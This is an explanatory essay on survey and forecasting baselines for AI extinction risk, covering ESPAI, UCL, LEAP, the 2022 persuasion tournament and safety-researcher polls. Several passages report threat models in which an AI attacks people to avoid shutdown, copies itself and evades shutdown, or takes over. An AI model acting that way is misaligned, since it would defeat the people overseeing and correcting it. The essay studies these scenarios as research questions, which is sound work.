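Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. She could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. It is hard to make a similar comparison for extinction by AI.

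In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers' percentages are as fragile as the public's. If they were, ESPAI's 5% would be nearly worthless as a baseline. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these were clumsy attempts to express a minute chance, or if many people sincerely held views above 10% and hardly anyone sincerely held one near 5%. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that has found the effect, and that even if it proved common among people trained in mathematics, the lower numbers might not be more reliable. Researchers who have thought most about the subject also give similar or somewhat higher figures, whereas we would expect lower ones if careful thought exposed the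 high percentages as mistakes.

The argument about whole numbers is the least convincing of these. The college graduates' median was also 5%, and it still collapsed, so it seems that people can answer 5% even when they believe the probability is tiny. The medians don't quite prove this, because the median would also have collapsed if everyone below 5% had dropped to almost nothing and everyone above had stayed put. The point about careful thought is stronger, although people can think carefully about AI without comparing its risk with that of lightning.

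Researchers are used to working with probabilities and many have considered the question before, so the effect on them would probably be smaller, though nobody knows by how much. A thousandfold drop would be far smaller than the public's, but it would still turn 5% into 1 in 20,000. As of September 2024, when the interview came out, the institute hadn't tried the method on experts or superforecasters. It was running an experiment on rare events whose true frequency is known, which can at least show which format gives more accurate answers for those events.

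### Naming the greatest worry

A survey can also leave out probabilities altogether. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had posted AI-related research papers online. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

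The UCL team presents this as a corrective to talk of extinction. It does refute the idea that extinction is AI researchers' greatest worry, but it doesn't contradict a median probability of 5%. If every researcher put the risk of extinction at exactly 5% and worried more about misinformation, which is already happening, 0% of them would name extinction in the UCL survey. ESPAI's own respondents fit this pattern, since a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh among the eleven scenarios they rated for concern, well behind false information.

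The UCL survey also shows that an open question can miss worries people hold. When respondents picked harms from a ready-made list, the use of data without consent was among their top three. Only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data when they answered in their own words.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew the categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into several categories. This broader group is still smaller than the team's grouping of four categories about the use of AI, which covers nearly 25%, but it is less marginal than existential risk alone. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat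 of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that a larger group than the 3% worried about control or alignment.

The two teams have criticized each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and that an organization focused on existential risk runs it. They also object that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. The objection about privileged knowledge has some merit, as Grace's team accepts. The objection about the extinction question is unfair to the survey as a whole. Grace's team also asked about those eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to loneliness, and let people add their own, which 115 did. It also published the spread of the answers, which is very wide.

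Grace's objections in the FAQ concern who answered. She gives UCL's response rate as 4%, against 15% for ESPAI, and notes that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, chose its population in a way that wasn't transparent, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but the two UCL figures count different things. Of the 99,516 people UCL emailed, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. ESPAI's rate was higher by either measure, since 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one.

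The UCL paper of March 2026 answers two of her points. It describes the population, people who had written papers in four AI-related subject areas, and explains that the analysis includes only completed surveys from respondents who had ticked a consent form. It doesn't answer her point about non-response. UCL offered no payment, and the paper accepts that the people who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

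Even perfect sampling would not remove the main difference, because the two teams measured different things. A model that gives extinction a 5% chance matches ESPAI's median researcher. If the same model always names extinction when asked for its greatest worry about AI, it names it far more often than UCL's researchers did.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even the organizers of a survey can misstate what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress at length and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the world. An early report on LEAP presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, stating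 that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the "rapid" scenario.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two numbers can come apart. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. Suppose this expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The calculation also works in reverse. On the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

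The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalizes the squared error, so the expert's best answer is the expected share, 36%. If it penalized the absolute error instead, the same expert should answer 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

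After Yarrow Bouchard and titotal raised the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but thought the institute should ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add separate questions that it can score. In a later wave, the panel gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026).

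A researcher who read the original sentence and then asked a model for the probability of rapid progress would have compared a probability with a share of votes, and might have reported a slant in the model's answers that came entirely from that mismatch.

### Putting the baseline's own question to a model

An auditor testing a model's answers should therefore use the baseline's exact question and answer format. To compare a model with the researchers' 5%, the auditor should ask the general extinction question and request a percentage. For the 23% from LEAP, the model should read the same three scenarios and estimate a share of panelists. The college graduates' 1 in 15 million should be compared only with a "1 in X" answer from a model that has seen the same ten examples. For the UCL survey, the auditor should ask for the model's greatest worry many times, sort the answers into the survey's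 categories and count how often existential risk comes up.

A single wording isn't enough, though, because the model may react to a phrase differently from the way people do. ESPAI has baselines for four questions, the three on extinction and the one on the division among five outcomes. Asking each in a fresh conversation prevents the model from adjusting one answer to fit another. If the model's estimates are well above the researchers' on all four, the auditor can say with some confidence that the model gives higher estimates than they do. If its estimates are above theirs on two questions and below on the others, the auditor should report that the result depends on the question.

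Each researcher surveyed in ESPAI saw only one of the extinction questions, so the survey couldn't test whether individuals answered them consistently. An auditor can test this in a model by asking it all of the questions, as often as needed. If the model typically answers 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, its own answers are inconsistent.

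## Forecasting studies that compare experts with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has run three studies of AI risk in which specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same months and in the same format. The wording of the questions therefore can't explain a gap between the two groups' answers. Two of the studies also asked members of the public.

Studies that compare experts with superforecasters isolate the effect of who is asked far better than comparisons between separate surveys do. They explain less well why the groups' answers differ. Researchers can randomly assign question wordings but not expertise, and experts also differ from superforecasters in their friends, habits of thought and reasons for taking part.

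### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters earned that formal label by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency. Others earned it through their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

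Karger described the procedure in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage.

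The organizers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For dates beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and scored higher for closer predictions. This rewards participants for knowing what others think, which may not mean they know what will happen. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

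The institute published the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts in a post with Rose Hadshar. Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
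| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 15 experts on existential risk in general were more worried still, with a median of 4.75% for extinction by 2100.

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', but only 2.6 percentage points higher. For 2030, it is 200 times as high and 0.02 percentage points higher. Karger points out that the ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the damage, as in a cost-benefit analysis, while the difference in percentage points matters to someone who wants to keep the risk below a threshold such as 5%.

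Answers varied more within each group than between the groups. Some superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and among the rest the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers ranged from roughly 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, so a superforecaster's answer can easily be higher than an AI expert's.

The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts don't seem to exaggerate every rare danger. The two groups may agree here because the geological record supplies something like a base rate. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats. Their estimates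 seem to reflect a general view of how fragile the world is more than a judgement about AI.

### What the teams argued about

Much of the argument was about whether advanced AI would arrive soon enough to cause harm this century. The less worried participants doubted that companies could keep improving models just by making them bigger, while the more worried ones pointed to recent progress, which had been faster than predicted.

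The other main dispute was over how an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics thought this would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. The other side listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also argued that an AI might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to survive.

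Participants also disagreed about whether people would hand over control to AI. Some expected regulators and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others expected people to hand over control anyway because it would be more efficient.

Few participants changed their minds. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median only went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Karger puts little weight even on this convergence, since other things, including news about AI safety, may have changed people's forecasts during those months.

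Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for some of the forecasters' reluctance to change their minds. They had argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous users, often waited more than a week for a reply, and found other people's notes hurried and hard to follow. Karger, who read the threads, remembers an expert basing a forecast on estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

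Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but makes sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, where they didn't risk embarrassment. But sincere participants would produce the same pattern if they thought the danger would come from systems that don't exist yet, because they would then make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

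### Who agreed to take part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who take part in that movement are probably more worried about AI than most, so the experts' 3% estimate may be higher than a broader group of AI specialists would have given. The study also lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. One commenter suggested that spending months debating human extinction with strangers is a more unusual choice for a working scientist than for a hobbyist forecaster, and that the experts who stayed were unusually open to odd ideas.

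Karger also sees reasons for error in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. The public gave much lower estimates when asked for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages, which suggests that both groups' estimates could be far too high, but both could also be too low.

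Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, is weak evidence for choosing between the experts and the superforecasters. In both groups, people who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of the risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. But five is a very small sample, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, who know one another and have spent years discussing forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

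Although their medians differed eightfold, the two groups agreed much more closely on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. The exception was that after the tournament, the superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear weapons than to AI when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of these threats.

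### Eight more weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more structured follow-up, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all AI experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and by others in effective altruism, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

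The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Neither group's median is a usable baseline for experts or superforecasters in general, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement. The study is useful for what it shows about the causes of that disagreement.

By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Differing expectations about the near future weren't the main cause either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding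 would raise the sceptics' risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so their expected shift was only about 0.009 percentage points. One of the strongest cruxes for the two groups together would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This set also included a halving of the population and a large fall in wellbeing, so the longer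 period isn't the only reason the gap narrowed.

The general question in the researcher survey sets no deadline, while the superforecasters' 0.38% covers only the years to 2100. A person who shared the sceptics' views could give 0.12% for this century and a far higher probability for the researchers' question. Comparing the researchers' and superforecasters' figures directly as baselines therefore makes superforecasters look more dismissive of AI risk than they may be.

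The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and inferred that a more intelligent newcomer endangers the species already there. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. More debate is unlikely to settle these differences. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

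### The panel that began in 2025

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT. More recent forecasts come from LEAP, the institute's panel, which has collected them since June 2025, usually monthly. For the panel, Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts a government would be most likely to consult. They recruited 339, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people from policy organizations.

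In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress and the public expected less. Forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but a great deal between individual experts. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

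By spring 2026, superforecasters' expectations about AI had moved closer to those of experts. In Wave 8, which ran in April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI will rank among technologies by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

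In Wave 9, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Superforecasters were the least worried group about extinction but are the most worried here, so they don't always play down AI risk. They may be starting from past frequencies on both questions. Accidents with 50 deaths are common and AI is spreading into the systems where they happen, so this method would produce a high estimate. It would produce a low one for extinction because humanity has never gone extinct. The public's ranking also changed. In 2022 the college graduates' median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the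 AI experts', but on the smaller event the public's estimate is far below both.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These are failures of systems in ordinary use, so a high estimate for them implies little about whether AI will escape human control.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

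| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

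Anyone who believes that faster progress is more dangerous must have an overall estimate between their slow and rapid figures. So if most of the panel believes this, the median expert's overall estimate for 2100 is between 2% and 10%. The panel's 23% for the rapid scenario can't narrow this range, because it was a share of votes and not a probability. Even 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. Nearly four years of fast progress separate the two figures, so one might have expected the later one to be higher. A plausible explanation is that the two studies recruited different kinds of experts. If so, "experts" is too vague a description of a baseline.

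### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Superforecasters are trusted because of their track record, and some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI capabilities, and the institute has published the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

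| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, though they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected.

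The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The climate specialists and the AI specialists were different people, but each group expected faster progress in its own field than outsiders did. That expectation turned out to be right in AI, though the AI specialists may have been partly lucky that theirs was the field that took off.

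Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the educated public. Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend.

A more recent example comes from LEAP, whose median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.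 The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof can't show that 60% was wrong, though it is evidence against the forecasts of the quarter who said less than 30%. Its early arrival is more informative. The median expert's 60%, spread evenly over the years from 2025 to 2040, would have implied a chance of only about 5% by November 2026. Most forecasters presumably expected AI to improve over time and would have given a solution in the early years even less probability.

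Some people did foresee the recent pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought human-level AI had a more than 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two hard benchmarks, including one of research-level mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and reasonably close on two others. The forecasts were too low on a test of hacking skills and far too low on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

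So worried people can forecast AI progress well. But they forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast two or three years ahead, and the survey had no comparison group of unworried people. The respondents also overestimated the answer to one question relevant to risk. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

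### Whether a good record carries over to extinction

One argument for trusting superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 over experts' 3% is that superforecasters' track record has proved their judgement.

There is some reason to favor superforecasters' estimates. They stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so they weren't just lucky. Their habits of starting from past frequencies and distrusting dramatic stories would help with almost any forecast. They also have less at stake than experts who have built careers on a danger and so have reasons to believe in it. People who think a danger is trivial rarely build careers on it.

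The superforecasters' record covers only questions that resolved within about two years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who are good at short-range forecasting are also good at long-range forecasting. Short-range questions also favor forecasters who expect little to change, whether or not the next century contains a break with the past. The simple rules did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

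The correlations between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If good judgement led to low estimates of AI risk, the more accurate participants should have given lower ones. More accurate members of the public did tend to give lower estimates, but some of the less accurate ones may just have been careless with percentages. Karger had expected an unclear result because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-range forecasts, so those forecasts couldn't show which group was more accurate.

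Strong forecasters also disagree with one another. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not cause extinction, and the group assumed that no other AI catastrophe would come first, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

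Superforecasters' record of accuracy is not a reason to correct a language model's estimate if the model's record is just as good. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If that kind of accuracy made superforecasters authoritative about extinction, it would make those models authoritative too. Kauk's models gave a median of 10%, but they were answering a broader question with no deadline, and most of the 241 were probably weaker forecasters than the few at the top of the ranking.

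### Underestimating AI is not the same as underestimating the risk

The superforecasters were the most wrong about AI progress, but that doesn't prove their estimate of extinction risk is too low. The risk depends both on how capable AI becomes and on what happens once it is that capable.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to forecast extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% when the same people had forecast extinction by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The superforecasters' median with the assumption was still lower than the experts' median without it, so expecting faster AI progress would explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

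Part or all of the apparent rise may come from the change in the question. The follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause of the extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%.

Other answers in the tournament also suggest that the experts and superforecasters agreed fairly well about what machines would be able to do but disagreed about how much the world would change as a result. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The sceptics of 2023 held a stronger form of the superforecasters' view, since they thought powerful AI was almost certain by 2100 but still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%.

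The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would worry less if models improved for years without showing any sign that they could copy themselves and resist shutdown.

Still, superforecasters' underestimate of AI capabilities gives them some reason to raise their estimates of the risk. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, and a superforecaster who accepts even part of that reasoning should have raised their estimate since 2022. Superforecasters gave their median extinction estimate of 0.38% when they thought AI had a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. They now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do, so the old median probably no longer represents their view, but we can't tell from their new timelines how far their estimate of extinction risk has moved.

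## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People who work on reducing severe risks from AI give higher estimates of those risks than superforecasters or machine-learning researchers do. The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the survey of machine-learning researchers.

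The summit's question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent expected extinction, if it came, to result from a collapse of civilization and a nuclear war. The researchers' question covered only AI but set no deadline. The 25% and the 5% therefore differ in who answered, which causes they include, and what period they cover.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and almost none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that share those values. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore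 have given very different answers.

Despite the group's high estimates, attendees on average leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves. By contrast, 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. The question was ambiguous, though, because some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one.

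### Who was at the summit

When the organizers published the results, a critic objected that they had partly invited people who already shared a cluster of views, had them read memos by prominent people with those views, and then polled them. He guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer accepted that the event selects for certain views, but thought that many attendees had answered before they read the memos.

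Another commenter listed five groups that he thought were outside the cluster, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more of the missing people wouldn't necessarily lower the median, because academics might lower it but MIRI's staff and the campaigners would probably raise it.

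### Earlier surveys

AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only two earlier surveys of specialists in AI safety and governance. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran one in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median was 30% for the same loss happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

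Under both questions, a comfortable future that falls far short of what humanity might have achieved would count, even if nobody died. Some respondents struggled with this. One answered 50% to the question about AI systems but said their answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading.

The answers also varied by employer. On that question, the median was 70% among the five respondents who listed MIRI as their affiliation and 26% among those who listed OpenAI. Bensinger had expected more agreement. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who best fit that description did.

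Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran the other survey in August 2020. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains that older surveys had sampled many kinds of AI experts, and that even in those surveys people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave higher estimates (around 20%) than people in ordinary technical research (around 7%). The 2020 survey went to 135 researchers at safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a single hostile system quickly taking over the world, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The medians for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%, so the group that worries most about AI had no agreed account of what would go wrong.

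The same respondents gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI at any time. Bensinger's two medians, nine months later, were two and three times as high, although he asked about fewer causes and wrote to many of the same organizations. Part of the gap may come from who replied, since MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation but only 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. But without MIRI and the people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's median for the question about AI systems was still 26%. The 2020 survey may also have made low answers seem normal, because its list of options had fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A model that answers 10% would match the 2020 survey's median and fall well below the summit's.

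### Who answered MIT's survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, though not necessarily a better baseline. It asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a safety organization or a think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team recruited them through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey.

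People who work on AI safety are a broader group than safety researchers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions risk managers at banks and other large companies, government policymakers, professors, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Many of them work on privacy, discrimination or fraud and have no special knowledge of extinction risk.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the average estimate was about 17%. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The 2022 tournament's estimates for 2030 were far lower, but they concerned a much deadlier catastrophe, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

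Each expert also rated the probability and severity of only those risks within their own expertise, so the 17% comes from people who chose to specialize in that danger. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be especially concerned about their own areas, and that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. The study is a reasonable baseline for what risk specialists expect by 2030, but it can't show whether a model overstates the chance of extinction.

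### The case for listening to safety researchers

The case for using safety researchers as the baseline is that they have studied the arguments about AI risk more closely than anyone else, and that studying a question improves a person's judgement about it. If both are true, their answers deserve more weight than those of people who have barely considered the matter.

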